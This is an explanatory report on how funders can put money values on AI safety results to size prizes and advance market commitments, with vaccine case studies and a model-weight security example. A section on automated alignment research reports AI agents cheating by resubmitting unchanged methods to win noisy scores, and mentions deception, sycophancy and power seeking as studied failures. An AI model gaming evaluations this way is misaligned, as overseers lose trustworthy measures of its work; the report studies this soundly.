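# Putting a money value on AI safety results to set prizes and advance market commitments

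## What a funder has to price

AI safety research aims to make advanced AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or theft. Governments, foundations and AI companies mostly pay for it in advance, through salaries and grants. A funder can also promise to pay for a specific result only if somebody produces it. The funder then has to set an amount, but a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, for example, has no market price. Methods for setting the amount come from economics, health policy, opinion surveys and forecasting. They measure different things, so the choice of method depends on exactly what the funder is trying to price.

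### Push and pull

Economists use the term push funding for money paid before the work is done, such as grants, salaries and contracts that cover costs as they arise. Under pull funding, the funder promises money in advance but pays only for a result that meets stated conditions. *Market Shaping Resources*, from the Market Shaping Accelerator, a University of Chicago group that designs pull schemes, describes this as the difference between paying for inputs and paying for outputs. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Market shaping* quotes Edgar Zapata, formerly of NASA, who contrasts a contract that pays someone to mow the yard with one that pays them to try.

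Public research agencies use push funding by default. The most familiar form of pull funding is the ordinary commercial market, as an interviewee points out in Statecraft's *How to Shape a Market*. Someone who invents a better car battery earns money only if the battery works and people buy it. The schemes below imitate that arrangement where no adequate market exists.

An inducement prize pays a fixed sum to whoever first or best meets a stated target. Britain's Board of Longitude offered money after 1714 for a way to calculate longitude at sea to within one degree. *The Case for More Pull Financing* (Dissanayake and Camps Adrogué, 2023) recommends prizes where the funder could recognise a solution but nobody has yet disclosed one, and where contestants can trust the funder to pay.

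A retroactive prize rewards finished work without a target set beforehand. *AI safety prizes* (OscarD, 2026) discusses ideas for AI safety including an annual prize and best-paper awards at conferences. Not having to describe the winning work in advance is an advantage for the funder in a field that changes quickly, but judging takes expert time and researchers may learn to please the judges.

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a stated quantity of a product that does not yet exist. The best-known AMC was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes how five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007. Firms then competed for ten-year supply contracts that capped the price at $3.50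 a dose, and the pledged money topped up the price of the early doses. A firm that developed a vaccine but delivered no doses would have earned nothing.

Pull funding is attractive partly because the funder doesn't pay for failures and partly because teams select themselves. A team usually knows more than the funder about its chance of success, and only a team that believes in its chances will spend its own money on an attempt. But the funder has to write down what counts as success. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a grant for "work to improve pandemic preparedness" with a prize for a universal vaccine at least 75% effective against two genera of coronavirus. The first wording is good enough for a grant, but in a prize it would let the funder claim that any result fell short, and teams who foresee that will put in less effort or stay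 away. Pull funding can also shut out people who can't finance their work until the payment arrives, and OscarD suggests combining it with push funding to ease this problem. Kremer and colleagues describe the pull money in an AMC as a supplement to direct research support, not a replacement for it.

### Why market prices understate safety

People can benefit from a public good without paying for it, and one person's benefit does not reduce another's. Knowledge is largely a public good. Once a laboratory publishes a method for catching dangerous behaviour in a model, its competitors can use the method too, and the laboratory can still use it as before. Firms that keep only a fraction of the value they create will invest too little in research, an idea Clancy and colleagues trace to Kenneth Arrow's 1962 work.

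Safety research has this problem for two reasons. The knowledge spills over to rivals, and the harm it prevents would have fallen largely on outsiders. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that enables non-consensual intimate imagery, whose victims bear costs that never appear in the developer's accounts. A developer who delays a release for more testing can also lose customers to one who doesn't. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that exploratory safety research has large upfront costs as well as spillovers, and draws the usual conclusion that private firms probably supply too little of it.

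Even a result that its owner keeps secret can benefit the public. If a developer installed a new safeguard without sharing the design, people who have never heard of the company would still face a lower risk of catastrophe, but the company would have no way to charge them for it.

Markets can still put some value on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The language model's provider may invest too little, because it isn't fully compensated for the surplus its safety work creates. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that the gap between private and social value varies a good deal from one kind of safety work to another, and that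 a funder should expect to pay most for the kinds buyers notice least.

### Social value, the cost of attempts, and the award

Since no market price will serve, the funder has to construct a figure, and people routinely run three different ones together.

The social value of a result is what it is worth, in money, to everyone it affects, compared with what would have happened without it. This is the most a funder can pay without making the world poorer on balance.

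The second figure is the cost of attracting enough attempts, where an attempt is one team's effort to reach the target, with its own cost and chance of success. This figure sets a floor for the reward, below which too few teams will enter and the money will go unclaimed. The floor depends on how hard the problem is, how many teams could plausibly solve it, and what else those teams could be doing, not on how many lives the result would save. Other rewards lower the floor, because a team that expects fame or later sales from winning will enter for less cash.

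The floor can also be far higher than the cost of a single attempt. The Center for Global Development's *How Big Should a Pull Incentive Be?* gives the example of a vaccine to cut methane from livestock, with an expected cost of $1.8 million per attempt. The commitment comes to $702 million because each attempt has only a 3% chance of success, so the funder needs dozens of them, and because the firms wait years to be paid.

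The award is the sum the funder commits to pay. It should lie between the floor and the ceiling, and if the floor is above the ceiling there should be no award. The funder chooses an amount within that range, often based on its budget, though economic theory also has formulas for it. The founders of Frontier, an AMC for removing carbon dioxide from the air, guessed that bringing the technology to a low price would take tens of billions of dollars, but they set out to raise one billion. Works in Progress' *How to start an advance market commitment* (2024), written by one of the founders, calls that figure more art than science.

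In the pneumococcal case, all three figures are known at least roughly. The award was $1.5 billion, which is neither the vaccine's value nor its cost. The best estimate of the benefit is 700,000 lives saved, which is worth far more than the award on almost any valuation of a life. The floor was probably lower than the award, because both of the original suppliers stayed in the scheme after the price had dropped to $2.90 a dose. Kremer and colleagues infer from this that at least one of them would likely have taken part for less.

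A funder who skips the ceiling and works from costs alone still puts a value on the result. They have to choose a target chance of success, say 70%, before they can work out what payment would make enough teams enter. *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation* (Sayed and Snyder, 2026, preliminary draft) shows that for any target probability there is some social value that would justify it. A funder who picks the target by feel is therefore accepting a value they haven't examined.

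### The chain behind a social value

Nobody observes the social value of a safety result directly. The funder has to build it from five factors:

$$V = \Delta p \times H \times a \times T \times c$$

- $\Delta p$ is the fall in the yearly probability of the harm, supposing that every developer used the result.
- $H$ is the size of the harm, in money.
- $a$ is the share of developers who adopt the result.
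- $T$ is the number of years for which it stays useful.
- $c$ is the share of the benefit that would not have happened anyway.

Because the factors multiply, a tenfold error in any one of them causes a tenfold error in $V$, and if any factor is zero, the result is worthless. The first two factors get most of the attention, but errors in the other three can distort the estimate just as much.

Adoption fails more often than inventors expect. *A methodology to estimate the size of an advance market commitment* (Arnesen, 2025) cites a new rice variety in Sierra Leone that was too complicated to grow without instruction, so untrained farmers got yields 14% lower than with traditional rice. An AMC protects the funder from the risk of non-adoption by paying only when users adopt the product, whereas a prize for meeting a technical specification does not.

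A particular worry in AI is how long a result will stay useful. OscarD gives an example from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. He points to the decline of sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into recognisable parts. A prize tied to one technique could become largely pointless within a year.

The last factor, $c$, is the hardest to check, even in hindsight. Ten years after the pneumococcal scheme began, Kremer and colleagues wrote that they still lacked a valid counterfactual, so they could not tell whether or when the vaccines would have come without it. Their best substitute was a comparison with rotavirus vaccine, which the same agency bought without an AMC. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for pneumococcal vaccine than for rotavirus vaccine. Since suitable vaccines were already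 in late-stage trials when the scheme was set up, Arnesen thinks it mainly sped up distribution rather than prompting new research.

The donors there largely bought time, and the same will be true of many safety results that somebody would have produced eventually. In that case $T$ and $c$ are not independent. If a method stays useful for ten years but would have been developed two years later anyway, the funder has bought about two years of benefit, so setting $T$ to ten years and $c$ to 100% overstates the value fivefold.

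### The running example: protecting model weights

Suppose a funder wants a security measure that makes theft of a frontier model's weights less likely. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day, and its weights are the numbers, fixed during training, that determine how it behaves. Someone who steals a copy can run the model on their own machines, outside the developer's monitoring, and can try to train away its safeguards. The funder has no reason to care whether the measure works by, for example, capping the rate at which data can leave the servers or keeping the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip.

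Pull funding suits this case relatively well. OscarD lists hardware security and cybersecurity among the areas where a funder could specify what it wants in technical detail, and is pessimistic about doing the same for alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. OscarD also warns that public prizes are a poor fit for sensitive areas. Publishing exactly how a security measure performed under attack could help a thief. Even in this case, the links of the chain differ widely in how measurable they are.

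Adoption is the easiest to verify, because auditors can inspect a developer's systems and confirm that the security measure is in place and switched on. But the share of developers who adopt it can overstate the reduction in risk, because thieves go where security is weakest. If half of the developers install the measure and the other half hold models that are nearly as capable, the risk to the world may fall by much less than half.

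A funder can partly measure how much a safeguard lowers the probability that model weights are stolen. It can hire skilled attackers to attempt the theft with and without the safeguard, and record how often they succeed and how long they take. The results apply only to those attackers under those conditions. They don't measure how often a foreign intelligence service will try, or how likely an employee is to take the weights.

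A funder can find out how long a safety measure stays useful only by waiting. Repeating the attack test every year would show when the measure stops working, which helps a funder who pays in instalments but not one who has to set the full amount today.

The size of the harm can't be measured this way. It depends on who takes the weights, what the model can do and what the thief does with it, so the funder must rely on scenarios and judgement. The funder also can't observe how much protection developers would have installed without the prize or commitment. That share could be large here, because the weights are among a developer's most valuable assets and it has commercial reasons to guard them, though not to the level that outsiders would want. Developers' security plans and budgets from before the announcement would be some evidence of how much they would have done anyway.

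### When a funder can skip the valuation

Often a funder doesn't need to put a money value on a result. Clancy and colleagues propose that a policymaker first ask whether they can describe the work, specify a successful solution, and identify the most capable performers. If they can identify the performers, paying them directly is often simpler. For example, if a group has built most of a monitoring tool and needs another six months to finish it, it makes sense to pay the group's salaries for those six months. The funder must still believe that the tool is worth more than the salaries and more than the next best use of the money, but a rough comparison is enough.

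Sayed and Snyder reach a similar conclusion from theory. In their model, pure push (grants) is cheaper than pure pull (prizes) when only a few firms could do the work, or when the funder wants to be nearly certain of success, because a large enough grant brings in every firm, while even an enormous prize won't attract a firm that expects to fail. Pure pull is cheaper when many firms are capable and the funder accepts a lower chance of success. The cheapest scheme nearly always includes some pull, so having a good grantee doesn't rule out a bonus for success.

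A funder can also stop estimating early when a more precise estimate would not change the decision, as with the pneumococcal AMC. Kremer and colleagues argue that it would have been worthwhile had there been even a small chance that it sped up adoption, because the vaccine was so cheap relative to its health benefits.

A funder does have to put a money value on the weight-security measure. Developers' own security teams, chip makers, security firms and university groups could all plausibly attempt it, by quite different routes, and the funder has little basis for choosing among them in advance. Developers also have a commercial interest in security, so an award could pay for protection they were about to install anyway.

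## How economic theory sets the award once the value is known

Once a funder has settled on a social value, $V$, for a result, the simplest offer is to pay $V$ to whoever produces it. A team that would receive the whole benefit will go ahead if and only if the expected benefit to society exceeds the cost of the work. The funder doesn't need to know that cost or the chance of success, both of which teams asking for money have reasons to misstate.

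If only one team is capable of producing the result, a prize equal to its full value leads that team to make the right number of attempts. Suppose the result is worth $1 billion, and each attempt costs $1.8 million and has a 3% chance of success. The team keeps adding attempts until one more would add less than $1.8 million to its expected winnings. That happens after 93 attempts, which is also where society should want it to stop. The drawback is that the team keeps the entire net gain, since it spends about $167 million for a 94% chance of collecting the full $1 billion.

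Competition among many teams also wastes money. Each team counts its possible share of the award as a gain, although most of that share would otherwise go to other teams. When 93 independent attempts are under way, each has about a 1% chance of winning the award (counting shared wins as fractions), but cancelling any one of them would lower the chance of a solution by only 0.18 percentage points. An award of $1 billion therefore keeps attracting teams long after further attempts stop being worth their cost. Entry ends at about 555 attempts, when the teams have spent the full $1 billion and society has gained nothing on balance. Stopping at 93 would have left a net gain of around $774 million.

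So with competition the award should be lower than the value, often much lower. Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared patents, prizes and research contracts, and *Prizes vs Patents*, a later summary of this literature, concludes from it that the best mechanism depends on what the sponsor knows. A sponsor who knows what the result is worth, but not who can produce it, has a reason to offer a prize. If only the inventor and the eventual users know what the invention is worth, a patent has the advantage that nobody has to estimate $V$ in advance.

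### Letting buyers reveal the value

A patent holder charges what users will pay, so an invention nobody wants earns nothing. But monopoly pricing shuts out users who would have bought at a lower price. That would be counterproductive for a safety measure, since a developer who can't afford it remains easy to attack. To avoid monopoly pricing, several economists have looked for schemes that use the information in market prices without granting a monopoly.

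Shavell and van Ypersele (2001) model an optional reward. The inventor can accept a government payment and give up the exclusive rights, or refuse it and keep them. In their model, this does better than intellectual property rights alone. The government still has to estimate the invention's value, but an inventor whose work it undervalues can decline the payment, so a low estimate doesn't discourage research that the patent would have paid for.

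Michael Kremer, who later worked on the theory of AMCs, proposed using an auction to set the price of a patent buyout. His model was the French government's 1839 purchase of the patent on the daguerreotype, an early kind of photograph, which it then let everyone use. In Kremer's *Patent Buyouts* (1998), firms bid for a patent, and the bids establish its private value. The government then buys the patent for that value times a markup, equal to the typical ratio of an invention's social value to its private value. Kremer's 1997 working paper, *Patent Buy-Outs*, suggests a markup of perhaps two. The government would put most patents in the public domain but sell some to the highest bidder, so that firms could lose money by bidding carelessly.

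This method breaks down for safety work because of the markup. A markup of two might do for a typical drug. But Arnesen puts the social value of the livestock vaccine he studies at $64 a dose and its value to the rancher at zero, and no markup on zero can produce $64. Weight security is a less extreme case, because developers would bid something to protect their own assets. If the winning bid were $40 million, a markup of two would give $80 million and a markup of 50 would give $2 billion, and the auction gives no way to tell which is right. Kremer also acknowledges that bidders might collude with the inventor to push the price up, which is a serious worry here because only a handful of companies train frontier models.

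Glen Weyl and Jean Tirole, in *Market Power Screens Willingness-to-Pay* (2012), would leave the inventor some power to charge users, but never as much as a full monopoly. Their reason is that a flat prize pays the same for two inventions that look alike on paper, whereas sales at a positive price show which one people want. A safety funder could apply this by asking developers to pay part of the cost of a safety measure. A developer who pays even a tenth of the price probably expects the measure to work on its own systems. An inventor could fake that signal by paying a friendly developer to buy, so the funder would need to look at who the customers are. The developer's payment also would not measure the benefit to outsiders, which is most of what the funder wants to buy, so demand is better used to check quality than to measure $V$.

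### Buyers who bargain after the research is done

A team may also ignore a well-sized reward because it doesn't expect to receive it. Once the team has spent money on research, a buyer can offer little more than the cost of production, and the team is still better off accepting than refusing. Economists call this the hold-up problem. *Market Shaping to Combat Climate Change* (Arnesen and Glennerster, 2024) gives the example of heat-tolerant sorghum. If a heat wave destroyed crops across much of Africa, the inventor would come under pressure to sell the seed at cost or give it away, so anyone who foresees that pressure has less reason to develop the seed.

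This problem is worse when there are fewer buyers. Suppose a security firm spends $50 million developing hardware that protects model weights, and only five developers could buy it. Once the firm has spent the money, each developer can hold out for a lower price because the firm has so few other customers. An advance market commitment addresses this by fixing the payment in a binding contract before the research begins.

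Kremer, Levin and Snyder set out the theory in a 2022 paper, which Arnesen describes as the only earlier framework for sizing an AMC. They distinguish products by how close they are to completion. When a vaccine is nearly ready, the firms have already paid for the research, and the AMC only has to be large enough for them to build enough factories. For a distant product, the payment must cover research as well as factories. But a firm with a nearly finished product knows its own prospects much better than the funder does, so the funder may pay more than it needed to.

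A fixed order gives a firm little reason to build a large plant, because it can fill the order slowly from a small one and collect the same revenue. Arnesen and Glennerster give this as one of two reasons why economists advised against an AMC for COVID-19 vaccines. The other was that every day of the pandemic was so expensive that governments wanted even the unlikely candidates to try. A subsidy large enough to attract those firms would have greatly overpaid the strong ones, so the economists advised governments to pay for factories directly, before anyone knew which vaccines would work. A funder who needs an AI safety measure within months is in a similar position. The equivalent of a factory might be the engineering time needed to install the measure across a developer's data centres.

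The 2022 model has one firm, whose research always succeeds if it invests. This simplification is reasonable for a vaccine in late trials. For a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve, the number of attempts matters most, and Arnesen added it to the theory.

### Building the award up from the cost of attempts

Let $n$ teams each make one independent attempt, at a cost of $c$, with probability $p$ of success. (In these formulas $c$ is the cost of an attempt and $T$ is the chance of success, not the counterfactual share and the years of usefulness.) All the attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

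$$T = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If the successful teams share an award $S$ equally, each team can expect $ST/n$ before it knows how its work will turn out. Teams go on entering until this expected share has fallen to the cost of an attempt. Setting $ST/n = c$ gives the pot that just covers costs:

$$S = \frac{nc}{T}$$

The funder pays $S$ only if somebody succeeds, so its expected payment is $ST$. This equals $nc$, the cost of funding every attempt with a grant. Arnesen makes pull funding look more expensive than this. In his example, each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the target is 70%. Funding all the attempts costs 23.5 times as much as funding one, but he says a pull fund would need to be 56 times the cost of one attempt. His own formula gives about 33.5 times, and since the funder keeps the money 30% of the time, the expected cost is 23.5 times, the same as with grants. In his model, late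 payment and a shortage of firms are what make pull funding more expensive.

The formula for $S$ doesn't tell the funder how many attempts to want. For that it needs $V$. One more attempt makes a difference only if it succeeds and all the others fail, which happens with probability $p(1-p)^{n-1}$. The last worthwhile attempt is therefore the one for which

$$Vp(1-p)^{n-1} = c$$

The Center for Global Development's Pull Incentive Sizing Tool is a calculator that takes a target chance of success instead of a value. Its example is the livestock vaccine, so $p$ is 3% and $c$ is $1.8 million. According to the accompanying post, there is no correct target, and the tool's designers often start at 70% and adjust. With these inputs, a 70% target requires about 40 attempts and a pot of about $102 million. The table gives other points on the same curve and the smallest social value that would justify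 each number of attempts.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds | Pot that covers costs | Smallest value that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $60 million | $60 million |
| 20 | 46% | $79 million | $107 million |
| 40 | 70% | $102 million | $197 million |
| 93 | 94% | $178 million | $989 million |
| 168 | 99% | $304 million | $9.7 billion |

Below $60 million, nobody enters. Above that, an extra $42 million raises the chance of success from 3% to 70%. A funder who offers half the money hoping for half the effect will usually get nothing. Arnesen and Glennerster make the same point about cement, where a new plant can cost $1 billion. An offer to buy $10 million worth of cleaner cement probably wouldn't cause anyone to build a plant, and any firm that claimed the money would likely be one that already planned to make cleaner cement.

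The third row shows that the customary 70% target is right for a result worth about $200 million. A funder who believes the result is worth $1 billion should aim for 94%.

The last two rows matter most for AI safety. When the value rises tenfold, from $1 billion to $10 billion, the award rises by only 71%, from $178 million to $304 million. The reason is that the first hundred or so attempts have already bought most of the available probability. A good approximation, when $p$ is small, is

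$$S \approx \frac{c}{p}\cdot\frac{\ln(Vp/c)}{1-c/(Vp)}$$

The value enters the formula mainly through a logarithm, while $c/p$, the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success, multiplies the whole formula. Mistakes about $c/p$ therefore distort the award more than mistakes about value. If attempts on the $1 billion result cost twice as much as the funder thought, the award should be $286 million rather than $178 million. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success instead of 3%, the award should be $375 million, which is more than the award for a result worth ten times as much.

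A funder who gets $V$ wrong also loses surprisingly little. Valuing a $1 billion result at $10 billion attracts 168 attempts when 93 would have been best, which wastes about $82 million, or 11% of the net gain. Valuing a $10 billion result at $1 billion loses about 4%. This is useful for pricing the prevention of a catastrophe, where estimates of $V$ can easily differ by a factor of ten. It doesn't help a funder who can't tell whether $V$ is above or below $c/p$, because that funder is choosing between a large award and none.

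### From $102 million to $702 million

Arnesen's published commitment for the livestock vaccine is $702 million, about seven times what the simple formula gives. His exact inputs (a 2.67% chance and a two-thirds target) give about $110 million, so rounding does not explain the gap.

Part of the gap comes from a more realistic picture of who would try. Arnesen assumes that six firms could respond, so each has to make many attempts. He gives a 75% chance that the vaccine is possible and a two-thirds chance that any one firm's approach is sound. With these numbers, his equations give about 67 attempts and a pot worth roughly $245 million to the firms.

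Most of the rest comes from delay. Development takes eight years and ranchers adopt the vaccine gradually over the following ten, so the firms wait a long time for their money. Arnesen discounts the firms' future income at 8.05% a year, the average cost of capital for American drug companies, and uses 2% for the funder. A dollar that arrives after 18 years is worth 70 cents to the funder and less than 25 cents to the firm. The published totals imply that the average dollar arrives after about 15 years. Over that period, the difference in discount rates makes each dollar of incentive cost the funder about 2.4 times what it is worth to the firm.

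About $208 million of the $953 million that the funder would eventually pay out covers the cost of making 92 million doses of the vaccine at $2.25 each, so that portion does not reward research.

A prize for software has almost no production cost, and the funder can pay as soon as somebody verifies the result. With the same costs and chances of success, the right figure would therefore be much closer to $102 million or $245 million than to $702 million. A funder who copied the published ratio of commitment to research cost would overpay severalfold. An AMC that paid developers for each year they kept a security measure running would be more like the vaccine commitment, and would have to allow for the delay in payment.

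The inputs are also somewhat doubtful. The costs and success rates come from a 2014 Danish study of a poultry vaccine, and the $1.8 million is an expected cost. A firm that completed development would spend about $3.4 million before discounting, but most attempts fail early, and spending on them stops. Nobody has comparable records for safety research, so a funder would have to ask teams for their budgets and experts for the odds of success.

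### When attempts fail together

Assuming that forty teams work on forty unrelated ideas is convenient but unrealistic. Real teams read the same papers, hire from the same few groups and often share a mistaken assumption. Some targets may also be impossible, in which case every team fails, however many there are.

If a funder has fixed a target chance of success, the possibility that nobody can achieve the result greatly increases the pot needed. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the result is impossible, and each attempt still has a 3% chance of success overall (so 4% if the result is possible). Reaching 70% now takes 67 attempts instead of 40, and the pot rises from $102 million to $172 million. No pot is large enough to reach 80%, because the chance of success can't exceed 75%. The required pot rises steeply as the target approaches that ceiling. Arnesen's paper illustrates this by accident,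 because it gives the target as 70% in some places and two-thirds in others. The difference hardly matters in the simple formula, but in his full equations, with the ceiling at 75%, moving from two-thirds to 70% raises the pot by about a third.

A funder who starts from $V$ is much better protected against the risk that the result is impossible. For a result worth $1 billion, the same 25% risk lowers the best number of attempts from 93 to 69 and the chance of success from 94% to 71%, but the award only falls from $178 million to $176 million. Extra attempts are worth less when the result may be impossible, so the funder wants fewer of them. That reduces the award needed, which almost exactly offsets the increase needed to make up for the teams' lower odds of being paid. This is a practical reason to estimate the value, even badly, instead of choosing a round number for the chance of success.

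Having few teams raises the required award less than one might expect, as long as their attempts are independent. A team with several attempts in progress gains nothing from succeeding twice, so it needs a bigger award to add another. Using Arnesen's equations, 40 attempts need a pot of $107 million if ten teams share the work, $124 million if three do, and $197 million if one team does them all. The required award rises much more when few teams and shared mistakes combine with an ambitious target. Cutting the number of firms from six to three nearly doubles Arnesen's livestock commitment, to $1.28 billion, but with a 50% target the same change adds only 19%.

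A broader target helps with these problems. Arnesen notes that breeding cattle that naturally produce less methane could achieve the same end as a vaccine and might well be cheaper. A funder who accepts either is therefore less likely to be paying for something impossible. A weight-security award open to any method has the same advantage, and it also attracts teams that are less likely to all fail together.

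### Teams that can't wait for the money

The formulas assume that a team is willing to spend $1.8 million for a 1.8% share of a $102 million pot. A large company might be, but a small firm would have to find investors, who want compensation for the risk and the wait. Arnesen treats risk aversion like a higher discount rate, and his results are very sensitive to that rate. Raising it from 8% to 12% increases the livestock commitment from $702 million to $1.07 billion, and at 20% the commitment exceeds $2.6 billion.

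Paying sooner shrinks the effect but doesn't eliminate it. If teams need a 20% annual return and wait two years, the $102 million pot has to grow to $147 million. Adding some push funding reduces what the funder can expect to spend. If the funder covers half of each of the 40 attempts with grants, for $36 million in total, and halves the pot, its expected spending falls from about $104 million to $88 million, because the teams are financing less of the cost at 20% a year.

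Grants make teams less selective about entering, but funding only half of each team's costs limits this effect, because every team still has $900,000 of its own at stake. Smaller prizes for intermediate steps also get money to teams earlier, but Arnesen and Glennerster warn that they are hard to target well. A prize for low-carbon cement that ignored price would reward mixtures far too expensive to build with. Similarly, a safety prize for catching deception that ignored false alarms would reward methods that raise too many of them to be useful.

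### Costs that fall while the offer stands

A funder sets the size of an award when it makes the offer, which may stay open for years. If attempts become cheaper in the meantime, the award will be too large, and the excess will attract duplicate attempts. A fixed award can't adjust to such changes. Spulber (2014), in *Prices versus Prizes*, objects to replacing market prices with government prizes partly because market prices respond to circumstances and so keep guiding inventors.

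The cost of some kinds of safety research may already be falling very fast. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI agents to do alignment research. The agents had to fix ten known kinds of misbehaviour in small models of two to seven billion parameters, including deception, flattery of the user (sycophancy), and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods and testing them. Each test took about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the results on three to five public benchmarks, and the agents could see one another's scores. The agents were not allowed to train on benchmark data or copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and the scoring program rejected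 methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The measure of success was how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score each method closed. Anthropic reports a range of 26% to 96% across the ten problems. For all ten, the leading method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost every case they reduced the misbehaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

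For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and gave them up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not affect their performance.

The paper estimates that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The $4 covers only the use of the AI model, not the computing time for training and scoring, the work of building and checking the benchmarks, or the salaries of the people who designed the system. The full cost of an attempt has therefore probably fallen by much less than the hourly rates suggest.

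The agents' advantage in quality is also smaller than the headline suggests. The human researchers had one attempt each, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the best of that many noisy scores overstates how good the winner is. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' best method was about 20% better than the best human proposal. The winning methods also made the models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the check on general abilities was too coarse to reject drops of that size.

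In the one trial of the same method on something closer to a commercial model, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it reached a score of 65%, against 72% for the released model. Anthropic employs some of the researchers and makes all the models in this trial, so an independent repetition would be worth having. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) does report supporting evidence from an earlier experiment, in which agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one.

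If the cost of an attempt at the $1 billion result drops tenfold, to $180,000, the right award under these formulas falls from $178 million to about $30 million. This is true even though the funder now wants 168 attempts instead of 93. If the funder still offers $178 million, entrants will make nearly 1,000 attempts and spend as much as the whole award, mostly on duplicated work.

Cheap attempts are also less independent than they look. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published technique, and on power seeking 95% used one family of methods. A thousand attempts by copies of one AI model could all fail for the same reason, so $p(1-p)^{n-1}$ may greatly overstate what later attempts add. Attempts can also win by luck. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score.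 When an attempt costs very little and the award is worth millions, resubmitting is a sensible strategy for any contestant, unless the funder limits entries or charges for each test.

This does not mean that all safety research is about to become cheap. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the newer title limits the claim to failures that are already well characterised. The agents needed a score to improve, and they received it within an hour. *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, discusses the study alongside work co-written by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, in which agents failed at open-ended research because they dropped promising leads too early and ignored outside feedback. The evidence for those failures comes from only two papers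 written by agents and involves some subjective judgement.

Prizes and agents both need a target that can be scored. The results that are easiest to set a prize for are therefore the ones whose costs are likely to fall fastest, and a funder who relies on last year's research budgets will overpay most where pull funding fits best. An award for resisting theft of model weights is somewhat less exposed to this problem, because a serious attack test takes skilled people days or weeks and can't be repeated many times quickly. For a target with a quick automated test, the funder could have a few agents attempt it for a week before announcing the prize. If they get most of the way to the target for a few thousand dollars, the planned award is too large or the target is too easy.

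## How earlier prizes and purchase commitments were sized, and what followed

The formulas above require a value, a cost per attempt and a chance of success, but funders have usually set amounts without all three. They have used an existing market as a guide, multiplied what others were already spending, or chosen a round number. It is often hard to tell afterwards whether the amount made any difference.

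### Where the pneumococcal $1.5 billion came from

In 2005 a working group at the Center for Global Development made the first detailed proposal for an AMC. It recommended creating a market worth about $3 billion, roughly twice the size of the one that donors funded. The group wanted to reproduce the incentives that drug companies have in rich countries, according to a literature review on Knowledge Portal.

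The pneumococcal pilot had a narrower aim because rich countries already bought a pneumococcal vaccine, and firms were developing better ones mainly for those markets. The donors' working group proposed to pay only for the extra investment needed to supply poor countries. In its framework paper, published by Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, the group defined success as factory capacity that firms would not otherwise have built.

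A group of expert economists judged the $1.5 billion sufficient after donors had already committed it, according to their report, which Gavi published. Works in Progress instead describes it as the amount the economists calculated would be enough. Checking a sum that is already committed can show that it is large enough, but not that a smaller one would have failed.

The economists were less happy with the payout rules, which they thought were unlikely to produce much new capacity. Under the final rules, a firm's share of the fund depended on how much it promised to supply. The projected need was 200 million doses a year, so a firm that committed to 30 million received 15% of the fund, or $225 million. GSK and Pfizer each committed to 30 million doses a year in 2010.

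Each firm collected its share as a $3.50 top-up to the capped price of $3.50 a dose. At that rate, $225 million runs out after 64 million doses, or about 21% of the 300 million that the firm would deliver over ten years. Critics such as the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières put the price of the early doses at $7.00 (*Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)*, 2020). Kremer and colleagues give the average subsidy as $0.75 a dose. Both figures are right, because $7.00 is the full price of the first fifth of the doses and $0.75 is the subsidy averaged over all of them.

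The $1.5 billion also excludes most of what the firms could expect to earn. At full volume, Gavi and the countries would pay another $7 billion for two billion doses at $3.50 each. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015) counted $851 million paid from the AMC fund by March 2015, alongside more than $1.18 billion of Gavi's ordinary funds. A funder who wants the same response for a product without paying customers would have to provide both the subsidy and the sales revenue.

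### Whether the AMC sped anything up

Even sympathetic evaluators agree that the AMC did little for research. According to Boston Consulting Group, the two leading vaccines arrived when their makers had expected before the scheme existed. Firms with earlier-stage vaccines didn't speed up either, although one of them, the Serum Institute of India, also had grants. Gavi's final evaluation, based on 71 interviews and more than 80 documents, also found no evidence that vaccines in progress were developed faster. It does credit the AMC with new packaging, particularly multi-dose vials, which lowered costs and helped expand supply.

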